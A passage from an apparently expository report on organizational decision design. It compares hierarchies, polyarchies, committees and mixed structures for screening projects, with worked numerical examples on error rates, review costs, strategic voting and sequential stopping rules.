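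In the example, with equal gains and losses, the best hierarchy has four levels when 10% of projects are good, three when 30% are, two when half are and one when 70% are. The best polyarchy has one unit when half of projects are good, two when 70% are and three when 90% are. Costly reviews reduce the best number of levels and units. When half the projects are good, a second level of the hierarchy adds 0.025 to profit and 0.55 reviews per arriving project, so it is worth having only if a review costs less than about 0.045.

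If reviews are free, a committee that requires the best number of approvals, k, never does worse than a hierarchy or a polyarchy of the same size, because it can use the same acceptance rule as either. As reviews become more expensive, the committee's profit falls fastest because it uses the most reviews. When half the projects are good, a three-member committee that decides by majority earns more than a three-level hierarchy until a review costs about 0.09. At that cost, however, a single reviewer would earn more than twice as much as either.

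When unanimity is the right rule, a hierarchy is as accurate as a committee and uses fewer reviews. If 30% of projects are good, for example, three reviewers should all have to agree. A hierarchy then makes the same decisions as a unanimous committee, but uses an average of 1.7 reviews per project instead of three.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An organization whose reviewers judge a project one after another need not stop at the first rejection or the first acceptance. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the best stopping rule when each review has a cost. After every verdict, the organization updates the probability that the project is good. It accepts the project if this probability is above an upper threshold, rejects it if below a lower one, and otherwise asks for another review. The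 thresholds are closer together when fewer reviews remain and when reviews cost more. Because reviewers are equally able, each threshold amounts to a required number of acceptances at each stage.

In the running example, half the projects are good and at most three reviewers are available. If a review costs 0.03, the best plan is to stop as soon as two reviewers agree. This plan makes the same decisions as a majority of three but uses about 2.4 reviews per project, so it earns 0.269 instead of 0.250. If a review costs 0.06, the best plan is to drop a project if the first reviewer rejects it. If the first reviewer accepts it, a second reviews it, and a third decides if those two disagree. This plan earns 0.203, compared with 0.190 for a single reviewer and 0.160 for the majority of three.

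In the cheaper case, the first verdict can never decide the outcome alone, so the first two reviewers may as well work at the same time. Koh (2002), in *Optimal Organizational Design in a Dichotomous-Choice Project Selection Model*, proposed starting with a small committee and then adding reviews one by one. This takes less time than reviewing one by one from the start, and it costs no more as long as the organization would always have asked for those first reviews.

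### The cost of delay

Delay makes a project less valuable because later profits are worth less and a competitor may get there first, as in a patent race. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each accepted project has a delay cost proportional to the number of reviews done one after another. Delay is lowest in a committee, whose members all review at once, and highest in a hierarchy, where every accepted project goes through all the levels. In the three-reviewer example, an accepted project goes through one round of review in the committee and three in the hierarchy. In the polyarchy, it goes through an average of 1.2 rounds if it is good and 1.8 if it is bad.

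The cost of delay can reverse the hierarchy's advantage over a unanimous committee. When 30% of projects are good, the hierarchy saves 1.3 reviews per arriving project. It also delays every accepted project by two rounds, which averages about 0.35 rounds per arriving project because only 17% are accepted. The committee is therefore better once a round of delay costs more than about 3.8 times as much as a review.

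The committee's speed depends on how its members communicate. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each of the n members has to report to every other member separately, reporting time grows with n(n − 1), so a large committee could lose its advantage.

They suggest that a polyarchy may do well where many reviewers are desirable, because its review costs and delays level off as it grows. In the example, a polyarchy of any size uses on average at most 1.25 reviews for a good project and 3.33 for a bad one. But a large polyarchy accepts nearly everything unless its reviewers very rarely accept bad projects, and such reviewers make it expensive. If each reviewer accepts only 5% of bad projects, a bad project can take up to 20 reviews on average.

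### Why hierarchies and polyarchies are usually suboptimal

In *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan asked how much the number of reviewers could change before a different structure became optimal. Koh reports that they found hierarchies and polyarchies tolerate only very small changes.

The condition for the best k explains why. With free reviews, unanimity among n reviewers is optimal when

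r·qⁿ⁻¹ ≤ β ≤ qⁿ.

Both limits rise quickly with n, so a given β lies between them for only a few values of n. In the running example with 10% good projects, β is 9 and unanimity is best only for three or four reviewers. With two reviewers it is better to reject every project, and with five, four acceptances are enough. When 90% of projects are good, requiring a single acceptance is best only for two or three reviewers.

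The range of n over which unanimity is optimal has length 1 + ln(1/r)/ln q, regardless of the portfolio. This length is about 2.3 for the reviewers in the example and exactly 2 whenever the two error rates are equal. It can be much longer if reviewers almost never reject a good project, because a single rejection is then very strong evidence against a project. For example, if reviewers accept 99% of good projects and 50% of bad ones, unanimity is optimal at β = 1 for any number of reviewers from one to six. A polyarchy can be optimal over a similarly long range if reviewers almost never accept a bad project. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's result is less of a concern for an organization with either kind of reviewer.

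Paroush and Karotkin (1989), in *Robustness of optimal majority rules over teams with changing size*, found that optimal majority rules are robust when a team loses members, which is useful if changing the rule is expensive. But Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees*, found that unanimity may perform better on average than simple majority if the committee's size keeps varying, even though simple majority is better at any fixed size when members are equally competent.

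Koh's 2004 paper reaches the opposite conclusion about hierarchies and polyarchies. If an organization can choose its reviewers' standards as well as k and n, and each added member costs something, then a hierarchy is the only optimal structure for a poor portfolio and a polyarchy the only one for a good portfolio. The argument depends on a claim that, with the right standards and the right k, small organizations earn as much as large ones before costs, which would make the smallest structure that works the cheapest.

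That claim conflicts with the law of large numbers, which implies that a large enough committee with a suitable k makes almost no errors, while a small one still makes them. The paper's conditions test whether changing k alone or n alone would raise profit, but not whether changing both together would. In the running example at β = 1, changing only k or only n doesn't improve on two acceptances out of three, but moving to three out of five raises profit before costs from 0.340 to 0.390. Koh's result therefore doesn't show that hierarchies and polyarchies are the only optimal structures once reviewers' standards can be chosen.

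## What happens when reviewers adjust their standards to the structure?

In the first model, a reviewer's error rates are the same anywhere in the organization. But real reviewers have reason to let more doubtful projects through when a colleague will recheck every acceptance than when their own acceptance is final. Sah and Stiglitz therefore built a second model, in which reviewers choose how strict to be, and it overturns some results of the first.

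### Choosing a reservation level

In this model, a reviewer who looks at a project worth x sees only an estimate,

y = x + noise.

The noise averages zero and is independent across reviewers and projects. The reviewer accepts the project if y is above the reservation level R. If L(t) is the probability that the noise is at most t, the probability of acceptance is

p(x, R) = 1 − L(R − x).

A single cut-off makes sense only if a higher estimate always means the project is more likely to be good. Sah and Stiglitz mention that this can fail when estimates of bad projects are much noisier than estimates of good ones, because a very high estimate may then point to a bad project. The rest of the analysis excludes such cases.

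Suppose again that every project is either good or bad, and let ℓ(y) be the likelihood of the estimate y for a good project divided by its likelihood for a bad one. A reviewer who decides alone should accept a project when ℓ(y) is greater than β.

Now add a second reviewer, who accepts good projects with probability p1 and bad ones with probability p2. In a hierarchy, the first reviewer's acceptance has an effect only if the second also accepts, so the rule becomes

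ℓ(y) > β·p2/p1.

In a polyarchy, half of all projects go to a given firm first, and the firm sees the other half only if its rival has rejected them. It therefore sees a fraction (2 − p1)/2 of the good projects and (2 − p2)/2 of the bad ones. If it maximizes its own profit, it should accept when

ℓ(y) > β·(2 − p2)/(2 − p1).

Since p1 is larger than p2, the threshold is below β in the hierarchy and above β in the polyarchy. Members of a polyarchy are therefore stricter than a lone reviewer, and members of a hierarchy are more lenient. Sah and Stiglitz prove that polyarchies are stricter than hierarchies for projects of any value, assuming that both bureaus in the hierarchy use the same standard and that the best standards are not at the extremes.

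The effect can be large, as in the running example, where reviewers accept 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, a firm whose rival accepts projects at these rates sees 60 good and 85 bad, so only 41% of the projects it reviews are good. A bureau in a hierarchy can consider only the 80 good and 30 bad projects that the other bureau would accept, since the rest will be rejected whatever it decides, and 73% of the projects it considers are then good.

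Part of the firm's difficulty is that it cannot tell new projects from rejected ones. If firms labelled their rejects, each could hold those projects to a higher standard. In the example, half of the new projects are good but only 22% of the rejected ones are. Labelling has a cost, though, and it would not help in a hierarchy, where nobody looks at a rejected project again.

Sah and Stiglitz saw signs of this conservatism in business. They wrote that firms often require an expected return of more than 20%, while average returns are considerably smaller. This is weak evidence for their model, because returns would also fall short of estimates in a hierarchy. Anyone who selects projects using noisy estimates will pick too many whose returns were overestimated.

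Reviewers in a polyarchy have another reason to be strict if the number of projects that can be carried out is limited, for example by the number of sites for dams. With equal standards, a polyarchy would accept more projects than a hierarchy, so its reviewers have to raise their standards to accept the same number. The better structure is then the one that accepts more good projects within that number.

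### When a polyarchy suits a poor portfolio

Sah and Stiglitz worked out one example in full. A good project gains z, a bad one loses z, and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −u and u. The ratio δ = z/u, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the size of a project's gain or loss relative to the maximum noise.

Suppose z = 1 and u = 2, so that δ = 0.5. Estimates of good projects then fall between −1 and 3, and estimates of bad ones between −3 and 1. An estimate above 1 proves that a project is good, and one below −1 proves that it is bad. An estimate in between is equally likely to come from either type, so it carries no information. A good project receives an estimate above 1 with probability δ, and a bad project receives one below −1 with the same probability.

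A strict reviewer sets R at 1 and accepts half of the good projects and none of the bad ones. A lenient reviewer sets R at −1 and accepts all of the good projects and half of the bad ones. Standards between these are best only in a polyarchy, and only when between 57% and 60% of projects are good.

If 40% of projects are good (α = 0.4), both firms in a polyarchy choose to be strict. Together they accept 1 − 0.5² = 75% of good projects and no bad ones, earning 0.4 × 0.75z = 0.30z per project. A hierarchy does best with two lenient bureaus, which together accept all good projects and 0.5² = 25% of bad ones, earning 0.4z − 0.6 × 0.25z = 0.25z per project.

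| Share of good projects | Polyarchy accepts (good / bad) | Polyarchy earns | Hierarchy accepts (good / bad) | Hierarchy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% / 0% | 0.15z | 50% / 0% | 0.10z |
| 40% | 75% / 0% | 0.30z | 100% / 25% | 0.25z |
| 50% | 75% / 0% | 0.375z | 100% / 25% | 0.375z |
| 65% | 100% / 75% | 0.39z | 100% / 25% | 0.56z |
| 80% | 100% / 75% | 0.65z | 100% / 25% | 0.75z |

Two earlier results no longer hold when reviewers adjust their standards to the structure. When 40% or 50% of projects are good, the hierarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than the polyarchy. The polyarchy earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good, whereas a poor portfolio favoured the hierarchy when error rates were fixed.

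This is because every estimate is either conclusive or uninformative. If fewer than half of the projects are good, a project with no proof either way is probably bad, so the organization should reject it unless a reviewer proves it is good. Two strict firms in parallel do this, and the second firm's review can only help because no bad project can pass it. If more than half of the projects are good, the organization should accept a project unless a reviewer proves it is bad, as two lenient bureaus in series do. In these cases, the reviewers could not do better even by pooling their estimates.

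Sah and Stiglitz drew the conclusion that if unprofitable ideas typically outnumber profitable ones, the example suggests that polyarchy is the superior arrangement.

### The cost of deciding independently

In the table, the polyarchy gains almost nothing when the share of good projects rises from 50% to 65%, because the firms switch from strict to lenient standards. They would be better off if both stayed strict, earning 0.24z each at 65%. But if one becomes lenient, its profit rises to 0.31z, partly because it now takes good projects that the other firm would have picked up later. The other firm has the same incentive, and when both are lenient they earn only 0.19z each.

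This is an externality, an effect on others that a decision maker ignores. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the more projects one firm rejects, the poorer the mix that reaches the other. But each rejection also gives the other firm a chance to profit from the project, and this benefit outweighs the harm from the poorer mix when the firms' standards are in equilibrium away from the extremes. Their joint profit would therefore rise if both were slightly stricter, even though they are already stricter than bureaus in a hierarchy.

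A company with several parallel divisions can avoid the problem by setting one standard for all of them. Competing firms cannot coordinate in this way, which Sah and Stiglitz regard as a drawback of independent decisions in markets.

Spending on accuracy has similar effects. A firm that pays for better estimates finds more good projects, but its rival would have taken some of these anyway. The rival also has to review each project the firm rejects. Firms therefore overestimate the return to careful screening. A hierarchy has to decide at which level to spend on accuracy. Accuracy at the lower level improves the set of projects sent up, but it costs more there because the lower bureau reviews every project. Sah and Stiglitz could not say in general which structure is better informed, because a higher standard may make information either more or less valuable to a reviewer.

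### How much depends on the kind of noise

The reversal disappears with more ordinary noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of z, so that no estimate is ever conclusive. The table shows profits per project as multiples of z when each structure uses its best common standard or, for independent firms, the standard from which neither firm wants to deviate.

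| Share of good projects | Hierarchy | Polyarchy, independent firms | Polyarchy, jointly chosen standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.204 | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.388 | 0.371 | 0.388 |
| 70% | 0.598 | 0.578 | 0.604 |

The hierarchy now earns more when good projects are scarce. When they are plentiful, the polyarchy earns more only if its members choose their standard jointly. Sah and Stiglitz's argument for polyarchies thus depends on more than a shortage of good projects. It works in their example because some good projects show evidence that no bad project can, so reviewers can be certain they are good.

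Koh (1992), in *Human Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, studied reviewers' standards in a more general model. According to Gupta's (1997) summary in *Communication In Organizations*, the second reviewer in a two-reviewer hierarchy sets a lower cut-off because the first has already accepted the project.

*Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making* (Koh, 1994) extended the analysis to n reviewers who share a goal and do not know who has already seen a project. As n grows, the best cut-off falls in a hierarchy and rises in a polyarchy. In this report's notation, a member of a hierarchy should accept when ℓ(y) exceeds β(p2/p1)ⁿ⁻¹, and a member of a polyarchy when it exceeds β[(1 − p2)/(1 − p1)]ⁿ⁻¹.

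Long hierarchies are therefore less wasteful when reviewers adjust their standards than when error rates are fixed. Suppose the noise is normal, as above, and half of the projects are good. If five bureaus in series each used the standard that is best for a lone reviewer, together they would accept only 42% of good projects. With the best common standard, each bureau rejects only projects with very poor estimates, and together they accept 92% of good projects and 5% of bad ones.

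Koh also found that a polyarchy has the advantage with very good portfolios and a hierarchy with very poor ones, as in the fixed-error model. His argument applies when a single estimate can be only so informative. If nearly all projects are good, even the worst possible estimate from one reviewer may not justify a rejection. A hierarchy cannot help in that case, because it rejects on one reviewer's word. A polyarchy rejects only when every reviewer does, and several terrible estimates together may justify a rejection. By the same logic, only a hierarchy can help when even the best possible estimate from one reviewer would not justify acceptance. There is no simple rule between these extremes, and Koh gives an example in which a better portfolio does not steadily favour either structure.

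### Voting as if one's own vote decides

Some reviewers get only a yes-or-no impression of a project, which Sah and Stiglitz call a signal. These reviewers have no reservation level to adjust, but they can choose whether to vote as the signal suggests. In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz used this case to defend fixed error rates. They assumed that a good project gives a good signal at least half the time and a bad project gives one at most half the time. Under this assumption, following the signal is better than voting against it, whatever the other members do and however many acceptances the committee requires.

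They did not compare it with approving everything. They reasoned that an organization choosing all its members' rules would never want a member to ignore the signal, because it could save money with a smaller committee. But a member who chooses alone cannot shrink the committee or change its voting rule, and may do better by ignoring the signal.

Take three reviewers from the running example who must all agree, with β = 1. One of them gets a bad signal. Taken alone, it suggests rejection, since a good project is only 0.29 times as likely as a bad one to produce it. But this reviewer's vote matters only if the other two accept. Each of their acceptances is 2.67 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one if they are following their signals. Together the three signals give odds of

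2.67 × 2.67 × 0.29 ≈ 2,

or about 2 to 1 that the project is good. A reviewer who wants the committee to be right should therefore accept despite the bad signal.

In voting theory, a vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome and sincere if the member votes as if deciding alone. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that it is generally not rational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all members want the same outcome.

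How serious this is depends on the voting rule. If everyone else follows the signal, a member with a bad signal should reject when rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹qᵏ⁻¹ ≤ β, and a member with a good signal should accept when β ≤ rⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ. The same two conditions determine the best k, so a committee that already requires the best number of acceptances gives its members no reason to depart from their signals. For three reviewers at β = 1, the best rule is a majority, and sincere voting is rational under that rule. Members do have a reason to depart from their signals when a law, a tradition or an organization chart imposes a different k.

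Juries are the best-known case. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled jurors who consider when their votes would decide the verdict. Convicting a defendant corresponds to accepting a project, so convicting an innocent one is a false acceptance. They found that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

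The same thing happens in the running example. With three reviewers and a unanimity rule, the reviewers can't all reject after a bad signal in equilibrium, because each would then prefer to accept. They can't all ignore bad signals either, because the others' acceptances would carry no information and a reviewer with a bad signal would prefer to reject. In the symmetric equilibrium, reviewers with a bad signal accept about 22% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of voting at β = 1, with gains and losses of 1 and no review costs.

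| Reviewers who must all agree | Sincere: good / bad accepted | Sincere: profit | Strategic: good / bad accepted | Strategic: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% / 9% | 0.275 | 64% / 9% | 0.275 |
| 3 | 51% / 2.7% | 0.243 | 60% / 9.2% | 0.254 |
| 12 | 7% / 0.0% | 0.034 | 60% / 15.4% | 0.225 |

Strategic voting raises profit in the committees of three and twelve because it makes unanimity less strict, and unanimity is too strict for this portfolio. But it also undermines the purpose of unanimity, which is to keep out bad projects. An organization that goes from two reviewers to twelve will accept more bad projects and earn less than the 0.250 that a single reviewer earns. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the committee would accept about 17% of bad projects and reject about 39% of good ones.

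The pivotal argument also applies to hierarchies and polyarchies. The last reviewer in a hierarchy of three sees only projects that the other two have accepted, so there is no need to imagine their acceptances. In a polyarchy of three whose members share a goal, a reviewer's acceptance matters only if the other two reject. If the others follow their signals, one good signal and two rejections leave odds of more than 4 to 1 that the project is bad, so the reviewer should not accept every project that looks good. The reservation levels showed the same conservatism.

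This is a demanding way to reason, and people may not vote like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested whether they do, using groups of three and six, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory well, but the groups' decisions departed from it.

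Communication weakens the argument too. If the three reviewers in the example could report their signals honestly before voting, they would all accept a project with at least two good signals and reject any other, so the formal rule would hardly matter. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other rule. A hierarchy has no equivalent of a mistrial, but its members could communicate.

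Gupta objected that each reviewer in the models of Sah and Stiglitz and of Koh can send only one message. In Gupta's own model, two committee members who share a goal exchange "accept" and "reject" until they agree, and they always reach the best decision if delay costs little enough.

### Less effort when somebody else will check

So far we have assumed that each reviewer examines the project properly. Sah attributed fallibility partly to how much time and effort people spend on decisions, and a later check reduces the reward for that effort.

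In this example, half of the projects are good, and accepting a good project gains 1 while accepting a bad one loses 1. A single reviewer from the running example who works carefully adds 0.250 per project compared with accepting everything. If a second reviewer checks every project the first accepts, the first reviewer's care adds only 0.025.

Suppose that reviewing a project properly takes a reviewer time and trouble equivalent to 0.05. A reviewer who cares fully about the organization's profit would do it if working alone. In a hierarchy of two, the lower reviewer would rather forward every project unread and let the upper one review it. If the lower reviewer is careful, the upper one is also tempted to skip the work, since a second review adds only about 0.045 per project it covers, less than the 0.05 it takes. The organization then pays two reviewers but only one reviews the projects.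 If each wrongly relies on the other, the organization accepts every project.

Incentives could restore reviewers' effort, but Sah and Stiglitz mention a common criticism of bureaucracies, that collective decisions make it hard to reward or punish individual officials. They also suggest that effort might matter less than this reasoning implies, because a good decision may take much more ability than a bad one but little more effort.

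## What is gained by combining hierarchies, polyarchies and committees?

Few organizations are a single chain of approvals or a set of independent reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large firm usually has committees reporting to people at various levels, who sometimes act alone and sometimes sit on committees. This is a mixed architecture, a structure whose units are themselves hierarchies, polyarchies or committees. Like a majority committee, and unlike a pure hierarchy or polyarchy, a mixed architecture can reduce both kinds of error at once, even with four reviewers.

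### Two structures with four reviewers

Suppose a company has two departments, each with a junior and a senior reviewer who must both accept a project. If one department rejects a project, the other can still take it up. These parallel chains are a polyarchy made of two hierarchies. Each chain accepts a project with probability p², so the company accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − p²)².

Now suppose the same four people work in two stages, with two reviewers at each stage. One acceptance at the first stage sends the project on, and one acceptance at the second stage approves it. These successive pairs are a hierarchy made of two polyarchies, and they accept a project with probability

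[1 − (1 − p)²]².

The table uses the reviewers from the running example, with half the projects good, gains and losses of 1, and free reviews.

| Structure | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Profit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 0.250 |
| Four in series | 41.0% | 0.8% | 0.201 |
| Four in parallel | 99.8% | 76.0% | 0.119 |
| Parallel chains | 87.0% | 17.2% | 0.349 |
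| Successive pairs | 92.2% | 26.0% | 0.331 |

Both mixed structures make fewer errors of each kind than one reviewer because no single reviewer can accept or block a project. The parallel chains accept a project if both members of either chain accept it, and reject it if at least one member of each chain rejects it. The successive pairs accept a project if at least one member of each pair accepts it, and reject it if both members of either pair reject it.

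The successive pairs are more lenient because two acceptances are more likely to be enough. There are six ways to choose two reviewers out of four. Four of these choices have one reviewer from each pair, but only two consist of both members of one chain.

### The S-shaped curve

We can plot a structure's acceptance probability against an individual reviewer's acceptance probability, p. A single reviewer's curve is the diagonal. Between 0 and 1, the curve for a hierarchy, pⁿ, is always below the diagonal, and the curve for a polyarchy is always above it. A structure that reduces both errors has a curve that is below the diagonal at p2 and above it at p1.

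The parallel chains have such a curve. Subtracting p from their acceptance probability gives

1 − (1 − p²)² − p = p(1 − p)(p² + p − 1),

which is negative for small p and positive for large p. The curve crosses the diagonal where p² + p = 1, at p = 0.618. It is S-shaped, being flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. The curve for the successive pairs has the same shape turned upside down and back to front, so it crosses at 1 − 0.618 = 0.382.

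A structure reduces both kinds of error only if its members' chance of accepting a bad project (p2) is below the crossing point and their chance of accepting a good one (p1) is above it. Strict reviewers who accept 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones are below the crossing point for parallel chains, 0.618, on both rates, so parallel chains of them would accept only 29% of good projects. Successive pairs of them would accept 41% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, a small improvement on both counts. Lenient reviewers who accept 90% of good projects and 50% of bad ones need parallel chains, in which they would accept 96% of good projects and 44% of bad ones, because in successive pairs they would accept 56% of bad projects.

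If reviewers accept 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, the parallel chains would accept slightly fewer good projects than a single reviewer does, and the successive pairs would accept slightly more bad ones. A majority of three would improve both figures, to 65% and 35%, because majority voting raises acceptance rates that are already above 50% and lowers those below 50%.

The economist Yannis Ioannides first wrote about complex organizations of this kind in 1987. In *Complexity and Organizational Architecture*, Ioannides (2003) argued that an organization can improve on its members only if its acceptance curve is S-shaped, and found this shape in both hierarchies of polyarchies and polyarchies of hierarchies. Ioannides (2011), a later manuscript with the same title, found the same shape in a model where the decisions of superiors and subordinates influence a reviewer's judgment.

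The curve also lets us describe a whole organization as if it were one decision maker. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) converts members' preferences into acceptance probabilities, combines these according to the organization's structure, and finds the preferences that would make a single actor behave the same way. If we measure how much someone favours a project by the logarithm of the odds that they accept it, as many models of choice do, the parallel chains in the example act like one person whose preference for good projects over bad ones is about 1.6 times as strong as each member's.

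### Repeating the structure

If four reviewers in parallel chains judge better than one, a company could replace each of the four with another set of parallel chains, for a total of 16 reviewers. Putting the four-reviewer structure's acceptance probabilities, 87.0% and 17.2%, back into the formula gives the probabilities for the new structure. A third round brings the number of reviewers to 64.

| Number of reviewers | Parallel chains: good / bad accepted | Successive pairs: good / bad accepted |
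|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.0% / 17.2% | 92.2% / 26.0% |
| 16 | 94.1% / 5.8% | 98.8% / 20.5% |
| 64 | 98.7% / 0.7% | 99.97% / 13.5% |

Each round moves a probability above the crossing point closer to 1 and a probability below it closer to 0. The successive pairs are slow to eliminate false acceptances because the reviewers' false acceptance rate of 30% is not far below the crossing point of 0.382.

Engineers knew this method before economists did. In 1956, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon studied relays, electrically operated switches that sometimes fail to close when they should or close when they shouldn't. They proved that a large enough network of these relays can be as reliable as one likes if each relay is more likely to close when it should than when it shouldn't. They credited the basic idea to John von Neumann.

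Sah and Stiglitz restated the theorem for committees whose members are themselves committees, and so on. They objected that the decisions become perfect only because the number of reviewers grows without limit, and that many simpler structures would do as well with unlimited reviewers. Simpler structures can also make fewer errors with the same number of reviewers. A plain committee of 16 that requires nine acceptances accepts 99.3% of good projects and 2.6% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than 16 reviewers in nested parallel chains.

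Sah added that people cannot pass on facts and nuances of judgment without distorting them, and may spread one another's mistakes. So even an organization that could hire people for free might never make perfect decisions, however it arranged them.

Later researchers studied what a limited number of reviewers can achieve. Kristensen and Knudsen (2007), in *The Human version of Moore-Shannon's Theorem*, argued that the theorem does not apply to human organizations in its original form, and generalized it to give the number of people needed for a chosen level of reliability. In the running example, a committee of ten reviewers that requires six acceptances brings both error rates below 5%. Nested parallel chains of 16 reviewers just miss this target, and the next possible size is 64.

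Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, covered the whole range of structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. They proved how to construct the most reliable structure from a given number of people, and showed how reliability changes as an organization adds or removes members. They meant the method for the complicated hybrids found in banks, purchasing departments and military intelligence. Their illustration, which uses a bank, shows that managers can apply the method to a real decision process, but showing that the recommended structure makes better decisions would require a comparison of outcomes.

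### Can a complex structure beat a simple committee?

Sah and Stiglitz wondered why simple organizations exist at all. They imagined splitting a committee into two subcommittees that must both approve a project, each with its own size and required number of acceptances. A simple committee is the special case in which one subcommittee is empty. Since splitting offers more choices, they expected the best split committee to do better than the best simple one, or at least no worse.

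The cautious half of that expectation is correct, but the complex version never does better in their own model. With four reviewers at β = 1, the best committee requires three acceptances. It accepts 81.9% of good projects and 8.4% of bad ones, and earns 0.368. The best split into two subcommittees that both affect the decision is the successive pairs, which earn 0.331.

This is because the number of acceptances contains all the information that the votes give about a project's quality. If exactly two of four reviewers accept, the probability of any particular pattern of votes is p²(1 − p)², whoever the two are. Every such pattern is therefore q²r² times as likely for a good project as for a bad one, where q = p1/p2 and r = (1 − p1)/(1 − p2) as before. So an organization has no reason to accept a project that Ann and Bob support but reject one that Ann and Carol support.

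The same argument covers any structure of n reviewers who all judge independently with the same error rates. Let aⱼ be the fraction of vote patterns with j acceptances that lead the structure to accept a project. Its expected profit before review costs is

αz1 · Σ aⱼ·C(n, j)·p2ʲ(1 − p2)ⁿ⁻ʲ·(qʲrⁿ⁻ʲ − β), for j from 0 to n.

Each aⱼ should be 1 if the last bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative. This is the same cut-off that determines the best k, so the best structure is a committee that requires k acceptances.

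Mixed structures set some of these fractions between 0 and 1. The parallel chains and the successive pairs both accept every project with three or four acceptances. Of the projects with exactly two, the parallel chains accept one third and the successive pairs accept two thirds. Exactly two acceptances occur for 15.4% of good projects and 26.5% of bad ones. At β = 1, accepting projects with exactly two acceptances loses money on average, so the committee that rejects them all earns the most.

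Nesting committees inside committees has the same drawback. *Complexity and organizational architecture* (Ioannides, 2012) found that committees are superior to other structures when every member is replaced with a copy of the whole organization. A majority vote among three committees, each a majority vote of three reviewers, accepts 97.0% of good projects and 12.0% of bad ones. But if the nine reviewers voted together by simple majority, they would accept 98.0% and 9.9%. The nested version can approve a project with only four of nine votes in favor and reject one with five, depending on how the votes are split among the committees.

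A committee can do at least as well as a mixed structure even when reviewers can adjust their standards, as long as they all use the same one. The committee could use whatever standard suits the mixed structure best. The result can fail when reviewers differ, because it then matters who accepted a project.

Ioannides also found that with unequal reviewers, hierarchies favour sorting (putting similar people together) and polyarchies favour mixing. Two reviewers in series accept a project with probability equal to the product of their individual probabilities, so raising one probability has more effect when the other is high. Suppose two reviewers accept 90% of good projects and two accept 70%. Arranged in two parallel chains of two, they accept 90.3% of good projects if sorted and 86.3% if each chain has one of each. Sorting need not raise profit, however, because it can also increase the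 acceptance of bad projects. If the better two accept 20% of bad projects and the other two accept 40%, sorting raises the overall rate from 15.4% to 19.4%, and at β = 1 the two effects cancel exactly.

### The frontier of possible designs

An organization may care about its error rates separately, for instance because a regulator limits how many bad loans a bank may approve. In *An Efficient Frontier in Organization Design*, the management researcher Felipe Csaszar (2013) mapped a "design space" of organizations to find which structures offer a trade-off between the two error rates and which are simply worse than others. He drew on Sah and Stiglitz's model, which he had earlier tested on mutual funds (Csaszar, 2012). He combined it with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes.

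The running example illustrates such a frontier. One structure dominates another if it accepts more good projects and fewer bad ones. Suppose one reviewer examines every project first, and a project that passes then needs one acceptance from a parallel group of three. This structure accepts 79% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The parallel chains, which also use four reviewers, dominate it.

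The parallel chains and successive pairs are on the frontier. A committee of four accepts 81.9% of good projects and 8.4% of bad ones if it requires three acceptances, or 97.3% and 34.8% if it requires two, and no threshold gives rates in between. If the organization can tolerate accepting at most 20% of bad projects, the parallel chains therefore accept more good projects than any plain committee of four within that limit.

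Still, a committee could match the parallel chains' error rates exactly by accepting every project with at least three votes and a random third of those with two. In a mixed structure, the same randomness comes from how it assigns projects and people to positions, which may be easier to defend to an applicant than an explicit lottery.

Csaszar used the model to study exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the use of what an organization already knows. He asked how far one organization can do both and how its size affects exploration. These questions are related to the two errors because an organization that accepts more unfamiliar proposals will miss fewer good ones but take on more bad ones.

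### Fewer reviews and less communication

The counting argument ignores the cost of reviews. When reviewers work in turn, a mixed structure can often stop before everybody has seen a project. In the parallel chains, a project goes to the second chain only if the first rejects it, and each chain uses 1 + p reviews on average. The expected total is

(1 + p)(2 − p²),

which is 2.45 for a good project and 2.48 for a bad one in the example. A committee that votes all at once always uses four, though it can also work in turn and stop as soon as the result is certain.

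The benchmark for how much such stopping can save is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. An inspector updates the odds after every observation and stops when they pass an upper or a lower limit. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Koh's stopping rule adapts this idea to a limited number of reviewers with an explicit cost per review.

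Wald also found a lower limit on the number of observations. If a structure accepts good projects with probability h1 and bad ones with probability h2, it needs on average at least

[h1·ln(h1/h2) + (1 − h1)·ln((1 − h1)/(1 − h2))] / [p1·ln q + (1 − p1)·ln r]

reviews per good project. The numerator measures how much evidence the final decision has to contain, and the denominator how much one review supplies. Exchanging the roles of good and bad projects gives the limit for bad ones. For the error rates of the parallel chains, the limits are 2.19 reviews for a good project and 2.16 for a bad one, so the chains use 12% and 15% more than the minimum.

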